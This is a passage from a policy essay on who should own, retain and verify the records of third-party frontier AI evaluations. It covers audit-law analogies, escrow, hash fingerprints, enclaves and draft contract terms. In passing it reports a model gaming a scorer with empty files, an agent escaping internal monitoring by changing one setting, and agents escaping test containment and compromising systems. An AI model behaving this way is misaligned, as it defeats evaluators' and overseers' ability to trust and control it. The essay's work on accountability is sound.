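The ban on training is easy to defend, though hard to verify. The ban on retention, however, would rule out searches like Anthropic's in July 2026, when it checked its own files for incidents. Developers that could not view the tests would also be unable to watch for attacks like those during the UK institute's test that month. The consent clause makes the proposal more workable, because an evaluator could agree in advance to automated monitoring, or release particular transcripts after a fault appeared.

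The proposal covers the model's outputs as well as the evaluator's tasks. This puts it in tension with the contract terms OpenAI published in 2025, which treat the outputs of an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. If a contract combined the proposal with those terms, OpenAI would need the evaluator's consent to read the 200 transcripts, and the evaluator would need OpenAI's consent to publish them. There is some sense in this arrangement, since each side would control the use it has most reason to fear.

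### The developer's case

Audit papers can embarrass a client or help its competitors, but they rarely endanger anyone else, while some transcripts from AI evaluations could. Developers also risk losing much of their advantage if the wrong files leak, so hiding bad results isn't their only reason for wanting control of the record.

**Secrets.** A transcript from an unreleased model shows what the developer's next product can do, and may include hidden reasoning that the developer never intends to publish. Evaluators who work on the developer's premises are likely to see more confidential information, sometimes by accident, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge.

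Auditors also see confidential information, and the Massachusetts court in the Ipswich Mills case held that a client's interest in confidentiality didn't make the client the owner of the papers. That reasoning applies well to the 200 transcripts, because a duty of confidence can protect them whoever owns them, and much of their commercial value disappears when the model is released. It applies less well to documents the developer wrote, such as a description of its training methods. Accountants' rules treat records supplied by a client as the client's, though the accountant may keep copies.

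An evaluator that insists on taking copies may also be shown less. Charnock and colleagues suggest that restricting copies taken out of the building could support fairly permissive access inside it. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary. That is sensible for trade secrets, but an evaluator often can't tell what information it needs before seeing it.

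ISED notes that tests of biological or cyber capabilities may need detailed questions and answers about making weapons or conducting cyberattacks. These may contain working instructions for causing harm. ISED would share such tests only with carefully vetted recipients who have a legitimate need.

The hazardous material in an evaluator's files is a reason to keep few copies, but not a reason to give them to the developer. The evaluator often wrote that material itself, and a biosecurity organisation may know better than an AI company how to handle it. Sending the answer keys to the developer would give more people access to dangerous information. The risk is, however, a good reason not to require long retention of every file. A seven-year rule is reasonable for invoices, but it would also require evaluators to keep working cyberattacks that nobody has defended against.

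**Security.** A large developer can afford a security department, whereas an evaluator may have only a handful of staff. If an evaluator tests several companies' models, a thief could also steal from all of them in one place. METR's two near-misses in 2026 show that the concern is realistic. OpenAI reported in August that a mistake in Irregular's test environment had let models reach the internet. This also supports the concern, although it was a failure to contain the models, not a theft of records.

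Evaluators could answer this objection by improving their security, but the smallest can't yet afford to. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a basic audit lasting from a few weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a security team able to resist a capable state would use up much of that. The Frontier Model Forum is right that assessors should show they can protect sensitive material before they receive it, but this concerns where the record is stored, not who owns it. An evaluator could own transcripts, or have a firm right to use them, while someone with better security stored them. Developers' systems are vulnerable too, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident later compromised some of OpenAI's own.

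**Help for a rival.** A competitor could use transcripts to train its own model on a stronger model's outputs, and it might not need many. In early 2025, researchers led by Niklas Muennighoff at Stanford greatly improved an open model's mathematics by training it on 1,000 questions with reasoning from one of Google's models. A few thousand transcripts held by an evaluator could therefore be valuable, especially if they included hidden reasoning. Brundage and colleagues also note the concern that information could pass between companies that share an auditor.

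A contract can forbid the evaluator from sharing transcripts or training models on them. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods before an evaluator's staff can join the developer they assessed or one of its competitors. Once the model is on sale, any customer can get its ordinary outputs, so there is less reason to guard the evaluator's copies. Hidden reasoning remains a concern because customers can't get it and a former employee might remember or copy it. The developer has a good case for strictly controlling that reasoning while the model is still among the best, but not for controlling the score.

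The developer also needs to know what went wrong so that it can fix the problem. In July 2025, OpenAI worked with CAISI to find and fix security vulnerabilities in its ChatGPT Agent. ISED says developers may need detailed findings, including findings about vulnerabilities, to improve their models. Charnock and colleagues describe how, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic used to monitor its internal agents. One flaw let an agent escape monitoring by changing a single setting. A summary that left out the setting would have been of little use to Anthropic.

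This case resembles that of the bank that needed to know which nine payments lacked a second approver, and the internal-audit rule is persuasive here. An evaluator that kept a serious flaw to itself to protect its test would be putting the test ahead of the test's purpose. But while the developer needs the relevant evidence, it doesn't need to own that evidence or have every answer key.

Repairs can also spoil the test. If the developer trains its model on the 30 runs in which the model wrote an empty file, the next version may behave well on those tasks and cheat on others. The evaluator would then have to retire the tasks it had disclosed. Losing them may be justified if the repair fixes a dangerous flaw, but it is harder to justify for a small correction to a score.

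### Who owns a file that both sides have?

The old accounting cases were about sheets of paper. In the Ipswich Mills case, whoever received a letter owned it, but nobody can own an electronic log in quite the same way.

The English Court of Appeal showed the difference in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014). A company that managed a magazine publisher's subscriber database refused to hand it over until the publisher paid. A mechanic can often keep a repaired car until the owner pays, but the court held that this right didn't cover an electronic database, because a database is not a physical thing that someone can possess. A 2025 Act makes it easier for English courts to recognise new kinds of digital property. The clearest candidates are assets such as crypto-tokens, which one holder can control exclusively. A transcript is different, because the evaluator can copy it without taking anything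 from the developer.

Copyright covers part of the record. The evaluator or its staff would normally have copyright in the tasks and notes they wrote, unless a contract transferred it. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, so the model's words, which make up much of a transcript, may have no copyright owner in the United States. But a British statute of 1988 gave copyright in computer-generated works to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create them. The developer that built the model and the evaluator that ran the test could both claim to have made those arrangements.

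Even clear copyright ownership would leave parts of the record unprotected. Copyright protects wording but not facts, so it wouldn't stop anyone from repeating that the model scored 30%. US courts have also disagreed about when a company may train a model on copyrighted text without permission. Confidentiality law protects more of what matters here, but the developer can invoke it over the model's behaviour and the evaluator can invoke it over its unpublished tasks.

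Ownership therefore depends mostly on the contract. OpenAI's standard terms have given ordinary customers whatever rights OpenAI has in the outputs they receive, but barred them from using those outputs to build competing models. An outside tester whose contract transfers its work to OpenAI and licenses some of it back may have a weaker claim to its transcripts than an ordinary customer has to their outputs.

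Copying also removes much of the conflict that the courts had to resolve. Either the accountants or the company had to go without the original work sheets, but an evaluator and a developer can each have a complete and equally good copy of the logs. Naming an owner therefore settles very little unless the contract also specifies what each side may do with its copy, including whether it may publish, train on or delete it.

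### Evaluators without a profession

An accountant who owns working papers also holds a licence, and can lose it. A US auditor can be prosecuted for destroying its papers too early and disciplined by a state board for revealing a client's secrets. An AI evaluator has no such licence, though if it did either it might be sued for breach of contract and lose its reputation.

The field is not close to having one. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance, the wider practice of checking AI systems, as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The Frontier Model Forum says accreditation is still at an early stage. The AEF-1 standard is a start, but an evaluator can decline to follow it and still call itself independent.

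Partnership on AI, a non-profit, recommends professional associations that vet applicants, investigate complaints and expel members. It also suggests that members agree to let the association see client information for oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation for AI auditors and a body like the PCAOB to inspect them. Under either plan, someone other than the evaluator and the developer could examine the 30 disputed transcripts.

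The absence of such a body matters most when an evaluator is sold. Suppose a rival developer buys the evaluator that tested the model in the 200-run example. A California accountant would generally need the client's consent to such a sale, but the AI evaluator's client would have to rely on its contract, which might not cover one. A developer that refuses to let an evaluator own transcripts outright may be worried about this.

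But internal auditors, too, rely on institutions that outside AI evaluators lack. A chief audit executive can take an unwelcome finding past the managers to the board, a right most outside evaluators don't have. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar right for embedded evaluators, under which serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Until evaluators have that right, giving the developer ownership of the record would copy the internal-audit rule without its main safeguard.

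### Does it depend on who relies on the result?

A simple rule of thumb would base ownership on who relies on the evaluation. If outsiders rely on it, the evaluator would own the working papers, as an external auditor does. If only the developer relies on it, the developer would own them, as a company owns the papers from its internal audits.

The rule works well for pre-release tests whose results are published. METR and SecureBio choose their own methods and publish conclusions under their own names, and customers and officials may act on those conclusions. The evaluator should therefore own its notes and have a secure right to the transcripts. By this standard, a contract that transfers all the evaluator's work to the developer is a mistake, even if the developer licenses some of that work back.

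The rule is a little harder to apply to methodology reviews. Readers may trust OpenAI's findings about its gpt-oss models more because outside assessors reviewed them, so the rule treats the review like an external audit, where the auditor owns the working papers. That makes sense for the assessors' notes, which they would need if OpenAI misdescribed a recommendation it had rejected, but not for the logs of experiments that OpenAI designed and ran. In accountancy, too, the client owns its ledger and the auditor owns the notes about it.

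Expert probing seems to belong to the internal tradition, but outsiders rely on the biologists' surveys too. The biologists only complete the surveys, and OpenAI draws the conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum describes similar work, which it calls supplementation, as designing evaluations for the developer's internal use. But OpenAI reported the biologists' work in its public system cards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and a reader who learns that experts tested a model will probably trust OpenAI's conclusion more.

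OpenAI is responsible for the conclusion, so it can reasonably own the surveys, much as a company owns the advice its consultants write for it if the contract says so. The experts should still be able to keep their own answers. Otherwise a biologist who had warned that the model gave a novice dangerous help couldn't prove it if the system card left the warning out.

The reliance rule works worst when a developer keeps a result secret. Suppose the developer commissions the 200 runs privately and learns that the sound score is 45%, this time with no cheating. It then hires a second evaluator with a test the model is more likely to fail, gets 30% and publishes only that. No outsider has relied on the first test, so the rule gives its record to the developer, which would then have the most control over the result that the public most needs to see.

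Public reliance is a good reason to preserve a record and let an authority inspect it, but it can't determine who owns the record without some account of who did the work. The public relies on the decision to release the model without extra safeguards, even if it never hears about the first test. But it relies on the developer's own internal tests in the same way, and nobody thinks an outsider should own the records of tests that the developer's employees designed and ran.

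The parties also have to agree on terms before they know who will rely on the result. A developer might order a private test in March and show the score to an insurer in June. If the evaluator deleted its transcripts in April because the test was internal, they will still be gone when the test is treated as external in June.

In an embedded assessment, the evaluator has inside access but reports to the public. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work continuously inside the developer and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Outsiders would rely on those reports, but much of the evidence would come from logs, messages and monitoring systems that the developer uses every day. An evaluator could own its notes and conclusions but could hardly own all of the developer's records. It would need a right to preserve the evidence it had relied on, perhaps on the developer's premises.

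FrontierMath shows that one record can contain material with different owners. Outsiders relied on the scores, so the reliance rule would favour Epoch AI. But according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, including the 50 whose solutions it was not to receive. Epoch AI could test any company's model on the commissioned problems and publish the results. Without OpenAI's written agreement, though, Epoch AI couldn't give another evaluator the questions and answers needed to check a disputed score.

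## What arrangement would give each side what it needs?

In the 200-run example, the evaluator and the developer each have secrets to protect, and outsiders want to be able to check the 30% score in two years, even if the evaluator has closed by then. No single holder of the record can meet all these needs, but dividing the record comes close.

### Four ways to hold the record

The evaluator or the developer could keep the whole record, or each could keep a full copy. They could also leave a sealed copy with a third party, such as a government institute or an escrow agent. An escrow agent holds something for two parties and releases it on agreed conditions. Software buyers use one so that they can get the source code if their supplier goes bankrupt.

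| | Evaluator alone | Developer alone | Full copies for both | Sealed copy with a third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Good | Poor, because the evaluator must ask to see its own evidence | Fair, because the developer can read the evaluator's notes | Good, if neither side can block its opening |
| Security | Only as good as the evaluator's | Good for the developer's secrets, bad for the test set | Two places to attack, and the developer has the answer keys | One more place to attack, but a thief also needs the key |
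| Repairing faults | Depends on what the evaluator shares | Easy | Easy | No help while sealed |
| Later verification | Nobody has a copy to compare | Nobody has a copy to compare | Good, because people can compare the copies | Good for anything lodged before the dispute |
| Cost | Security, for a small organisation | Lowest | Security, for both | A custodian's fee and rules for opening |
| If the evaluator closes | The record may disappear or go to a buyer | It survives under the developer's control | It survives under the developer's control | It survives outside the developer's control |

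The best arrangement is for the evaluator to keep the complete working file, the developer to get the parts it needs, and a custodian to hold a sealed copy of everything. If both sides had full copies, the developer would have the answer keys to all 40 tasks. A sealed copy avoids this, but nobody can use it for everyday work, so someone also needs a working copy.

Storage would cost almost nothing, because the 200 transcripts, at 10,000 words each, would take up only about 12 megabytes. It would be harder to find a custodian that can keep the file confidential and to agree on when the custodian may open it.

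A government institute would probably outlast a small evaluator, and it may have better security. But the UK and US institutes also test frontier models, and a developer may not want a government to have its secrets. A private escrow agent has fewer conflicts of interest, but the FTC could serve a demand on it as easily as on the evaluator.

Encrypting the record can reduce how much anyone has to trust the custodian. The evaluator could split the decryption key into three shares, any two of which open the record, then keep one and give the others to the custodian and a second evaluator. If the first evaluator closed, the other two could still open the record. The developer would have no share, so it couldn't read the test answers or stop anyone from checking the score. The custodian and the second evaluator could together open the record without good reason, so the contract should forbid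 that.

### The 200 runs, item by item

This table divides the record between the two sides. "Sealed" means that the custodian also gets a sealed copy.

| Item | Owner | Who keeps it | What the developer can see | Who controls publication | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | Evaluator | Evaluator; sealed | Only tasks it needs to fix a serious flaw | Evaluator | Five years, or less if dangerous |
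| Transcripts | Each side owns its copy | Evaluator; sealed | Runs it needs to fix a flaw | Evaluator, except for secrets | Five years |
| Hidden reasoning | Developer | Developer; sealed | Everything | Developer | Five years |
| Scores | Evaluator | Both; sealed | Everything | Evaluator | Five years |
| Notes | Evaluator | Evaluator; sealed | Nothing | Evaluator | Five years |
| Correspondence | Whoever wrote it | Both; sealed | Everything | Either side, except for secrets | Five years |
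| Drafts | Evaluator | Evaluator; sealed | Drafts sent for comment | Evaluator | Five years if the developer saw them |
| Report | Evaluator | Both; sealed | Everything | Evaluator, except for secrets | Permanently |

The model attempted each task five times, so the 30 disputed runs come from at least six of the 40 tasks. Giving the developer all 30 transcripts would spoil at least 15% of the test, unless the developer already had the prompts stored on its servers. The runs from one task would be enough to show the developer the empty-file trick, though the developer might need more if the model used several tricks.

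The evaluator should be able to reread the model's hidden reasoning for as long as it has to defend its conclusions. Apollo Research's finding about GPT-5.5 depended on such reasoning. A sealed copy would preserve that evidence even if the developer deleted its own.

Auditors can discard most superseded drafts before the lock date, but an evaluator should keep every draft it showed the developer. Anyone who suspects that the drop from 45% to 30% was a favour to the developer will want to know whether it came before or after the developer commented.

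The AICPA's four categories of accountants' records help with about half of these items. The developer's setup guide is a client-provided record, the report is a work product, and the evaluator's notes are working papers. The fourth category, member-prepared records, covers what the client needs to complete its own books. A similar test for the disputed transcripts would be whether the developer needs them to fix its model. But accountants can withhold member-prepared records over unpaid fees, and an evaluator shouldn't withhold information about a dangerous flaw for that reason.

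The categories fit the test set badly. Working papers, as the AICPA defines them, exist solely for one engagement, but the evaluator will reuse its 40 tasks on other companies' models. The categories don't fit the transcripts well either, because the client's own model generated much of the text during the test.

### A fingerprint of the file

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, would let anyone who opens the record in two years check whether someone has changed it. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 64 characters, whatever the file's length. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. A cautious evaluator could use two methods in case someone breaks one of them.

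For the 200 transcripts, the process would go like this:

1. On the lock date, the evaluator calculates a fingerprint for each transcript.
2. It joins the fingerprints in pairs, calculates a new fingerprint for each pair, and repeats this until only one remains.
3. It sends the last fingerprint to an outside timestamping service, which signs it with the date and time.
4. Two years later, someone doubts one of the runs. The evaluator shows them that transcript and at most eight other fingerprints, which are enough to recalculate the last one. If the result matches, the transcript hasn't changed since the lock date.

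The evaluator doesn't have to reveal the other 199 transcripts, and the timestamping service never sees any of them. Short files need extra care. If a file contained only the number of successful runs, a developer could calculate the fingerprints of all 201 possible numbers and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the file before calculating its fingerprint prevents this.

The fingerprint has to go to an outsider. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that others must still trust an organisation that keeps its own tamper-evident log. *Mandato* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, uses outside timestamps and notes that EU law presumes the integrity of records sealed by officially qualified providers. If KPMG had lodged a fingerprint of its Carillion file with an outsider, the minutes its staff wrote during the inspection would not have matched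 it.

Fingerprints also make it easier to destroy dangerous material early. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that deleting old records can make the remaining ones impossible to verify unless someone keeps the fingerprints of the deleted records. An evaluator could destroy a working cyberattack, keep its fingerprint, and still prove that the rest of the file was unaltered.

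### The runs that never reached the file

A fingerprint can't show that the file was complete when the evaluator deposited it. If the evaluator ran the test 400 times and included only the 200 runs that gave the score it wanted, the fingerprint would be the same as if those were the only runs.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a general version of this point. If two different histories leave the same records, nobody can tell from those records which history happened. Signatures don't help, because they protect only the entries someone chose to write. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another logging system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness as well. An auditor can detect that entries were deleted after the system recorded them, but can rule out other omissions only if nothing can bypass the recorder.

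Zhao's remedy is a second record, written by someone the first party doesn't control. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with software that runs AI agents. They made the software falsify its own log in 28 runs, leaving out one of the model's replies in half and inventing a sentence in the others. The log's chain of fingerprints passed verification every time, but a separate record kept outside the software exposed every falsehood. In another test, with the checking rules fixed in advance, comparing the two records revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

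The researchers also retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 exchanges with the model, and all of them matched the outside record exactly. A developer whose servers process an evaluator's prompts could therefore supply the second record. Under zero data retention, the developer would normally delete that record, but it could keep a fingerprint of each exchange and delete only the text. It could then show if the evaluator had filed fewer exchanges than took place, without having a copy of the tasks.

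The developer's record wouldn't be enough to check everything. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues made the software report a failed test to the model as a pass, so the outside copy of the messages contained the same false result. Only a separate log of the test program's exit codes showed the failure. Likewise, the developer's copy of the 200 runs wouldn't show how the evaluator's scoring program had reached its 90 passes. The tasks in these experiments also lasted at most seven minutes, much less than many frontier evaluations.

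It would also help if the evaluator told the custodian, before the first run, which model it was about to test and how many tasks and runs it planned. If it announced 400 runs and filed only 200, it would have to explain the difference. If every evaluator gave this notice, developers would find it harder to commission two tests and publish only the better result.

### Testing inside a sealed computer

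Fingerprints protect the record after a test, but both sides also need to protect their secrets during it. They can do this with a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a statement, called an attestation, of which software the enclave is running. The evaluator can then bring its tasks and the developer its model to the same machine without showing each other their secrets.

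OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the procedure. The two sides first supplied fake versions of their secrets, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real ones. Both then reviewed and approved the code and could check the enclave's attestation. The real files were sent to the enclave over an encrypted connection. The enclave ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

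The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. But OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial didn't achieve the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets. The model was GPT-2, an old public model that stood in for Anthropic's, and the test set was five rows of a biology dataset. The researcher could also see the model's full design.

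A later pilot did involve real secrets. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside organisations had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own.

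*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes significant limits to the pilot. AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code Google brought into the enclave. The setup used one graphics processor (GPU), but the largest models need many. An enclave's protection also assumes that the cloud provider won't collude with the chip maker. In this pilot, Google, whose model was being tested, was also the cloud provider, and its own services verified the attestation.

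The computing cost depends heavily on the hardware. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran safety tests on a small model in an enclave without a GPU. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), compared with $2.61 on similar processors outside an enclave and $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. The enclave cost nearly 50 times as much as the GPU, mostly because it ran without one.

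GPU enclaves add far less overhead. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that encryption slowed models by about 1–3% when they were well configured and by 30–40% with standard software. They work for the company Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection holds. Checking the enclave itself adds little delay, about 1.2 seconds for one attestation in *EnclaveX* (2026).

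A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical alternative that lets a developer prove a result about its model without revealing the model or relying on special chips. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to a fixed version of the model before the auditor chooses the test, so it can't adjust the model to fit the test. Producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, which is still small by frontier standards. The scheme makes the test text public, so it protects the developer's secrets but not the evaluator's.

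None of these methods would have caught the mistake in the 200-run example. An attestation could prove that the 45% score came from a particular model, test set and scoring program, but the scoring program would still have accepted empty files. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave releases only one overall result, so nobody could read the 30 transcripts afterwards. In the Google pilot, AVERI received the model's answers and judged them itself. Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, so it had no second copy to compare. An evaluator that uses an enclave should therefore take the transcripts out in encrypted form and deposit a sealed copy.

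### Draft terms for a contract

An evaluator and a developer could agree on these terms without waiting for a new law or better hardware:

1. *Ownership.* The evaluator owns its tasks, answer keys, scores, notes, drafts and report. The developer owns the documents it supplies and the model's hidden reasoning. Each side may keep and study its own copy of the transcripts, but neither may train a model on them unless the other agrees in writing.
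2. *Lock date.* The evaluator lodges a fingerprint of the file before it shows the developer any findings, and another within 14 days of signing the final report. After the second date, nobody may delete anything, and every addition must show who made it, when and why.
3. *Retention.* Both sides keep their parts of the record for five years after the lock date, or longer if a dispute or official investigation is under way. The evaluator may destroy dangerous material earlier if the custodian agrees, but must keep its fingerprint and a description. If the evaluator closes, its copy goes to the custodian. If another company buys the evaluator, the copy also goes to the custodian unless the developer approves the buyer.
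4. *The developer's access to findings.* The evaluator reports any dangerous flaw within two working days and supplies the evidence needed to fix it, even if the developer hasn't paid. The developer may not demand the evaluator's notes or any other answer keys.
5. *Publication.* The developer has 30 days to identify secrets in the report. It may not remove a finding because it disagrees with it. The evaluator tells readers what kind of material is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it. An arbitrator settles disputes about what counts as a secret.
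6. *Regulators.* Either side hands over whatever the law requires, and may volunteer evidence of serious danger to the authorities named in the contract. It tells the other side unless the law forbids this.

The early fingerprint matters because it helps an inspector establish when a score changed. If the evaluator corrected the score to 30% before speaking to the developer, the first file will contain the correction. If the first file has 45% and the second has 30%, the inspector will know to look closely at what happened in between. Germer (2026) makes a similar point in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, arguing that federal oversight begins too late without records made at the time.

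Keeping the record for five years is a compromise. It matches the period the state AI laws set for redacted information and is two years shorter than the seven required by the auditors' rule. A developer that still offers the model after five years could pay for longer storage.

Developers are most likely to resist the terms that let evaluators publish findings and volunteer evidence to regulators. OpenAI's published contracts give it a veto over publication, and an evaluator that needs access may not be able to refuse such a term. But the publication term is realistic, because SecureBio's policy and METR's later agreement with Anthropic already contain parts of it. The right to volunteer evidence goes further, so the proposed contract limits it to serious danger and named authorities.

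Standard terms would help the weaker party. Brundage and colleagues argue that such terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. If most evaluators insisted on the same lock date and publication rule, a developer couldn't easily find an evaluator that would accept weaker terms.

### Who would inspect the evaluators?

A contract can require an evaluator to keep good records, but the developer has little reason to complain about bad records that support a flattering score. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, with standards approved by a government. The non-profit would accredit AI auditors and inspect their work, and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. One inspection method Brundage and colleagues suggest is to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first.

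In the 200-run example, an inspector could open the locked file without waiting for a complaint, check the scoring program, and see who had approved the correction.

Lawmakers have considered parts of this idea. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, observes that Illinois has required an audit by a profession that doesn't yet exist. A California bill, SB 813, would create a commission to set standards for AI auditors and procedures for suspending or ending their registration, according to the California State Assembly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on federal oversight of frontier AI, would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. These reports could reveal a conflict of interest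 across the industry, but they wouldn't replace reading an evaluator's files.

The PCAOB's budget of $362.1 million would be far too large for a field with so few evaluators, and a much smaller body might be enough. Thirty staff at $400,000 each, including overheads, would cost $12 million a year, about 3% of the PCAOB's budget. Congress has considered larger sums for AI oversight. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that a House discussion draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year.

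The harder question is who should pay. Brundage and colleagues want the body to have several sources of funding and to pay above government salaries so it can compete with AI companies for staff. A compulsory fee on developers would be safer than donations, because a developer that disliked an inspection couldn't stop paying. Inspections would also take up evaluators' time, so the smallest evaluators might need lighter inspections.

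An inspector can be captured, becoming too friendly with the industry or too dependent on politicians. Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside AI and auditing significant representation on the inspector's board, let several governments appoint and remove members, and set clear rules on conflicts of interest. These safeguards seem sensible, but governments that disagree about AI might also disagree about the board.

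The PCAOB's recent history is a warning about political control. Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Needs Structural Reform, Insulation From Politics* (2026) reports that new members replaced the entire board on January 30, 2026. The board brought 37 disciplinary cases against auditors in 2025, down from 51, and its financial penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). A one-year drop could have several causes, and the board finished most of the 37 cases before its former chair was forced out in July 2025.

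Inspection results are also hard for outsiders to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) asks whether the largest firms have really improved or whether the SEC has made their inspector, the PCAOB, more lenient. It concedes that any answer is speculative because the PCAOB's internal processes aren't public. An AI inspector could reduce this problem by publishing how it chose which files to inspect and how often a second auditor reached the same conclusion.

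People disagree about how to protect such a body. Christina Ho, a former PCAOB board member, wants Congress to fold the PCAOB into the SEC within three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator*. That would make the PCAOB more accountable to Congress but could also expose it to more political pressure. A captured inspector might be worse than none if its approval made weak evaluations look reliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

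A rule about how to test an AI agent could be obsolete by the time it took effect. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Audit regulation moves slowly even when the change is simple. For example, the PCAOB's 14-day deadline for closing files will have taken more than two years to reach smaller firms.

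Brundage and colleagues answer that the body should set lasting goals and let the methods change. That works well for records, because an inspector doesn't need the latest test of hacking ability to see that an evaluator deleted its transcripts or changed a score without explanation. Judging whether the test was good is harder, and an inspector that avoided this question might approve well-documented but useless evaluations.

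Creating the body could also take years. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of auditors' work. Evaluators could also inspect a few of each other's locked files every year, if their contracts allowed it. They would understand the work better than most outsiders, but they might go easy on colleagues who would soon be inspecting them. US accounting firms reviewed one another's work before Congress created the PCAOB, but those reviews didn't prevent Andersen's misconduct.
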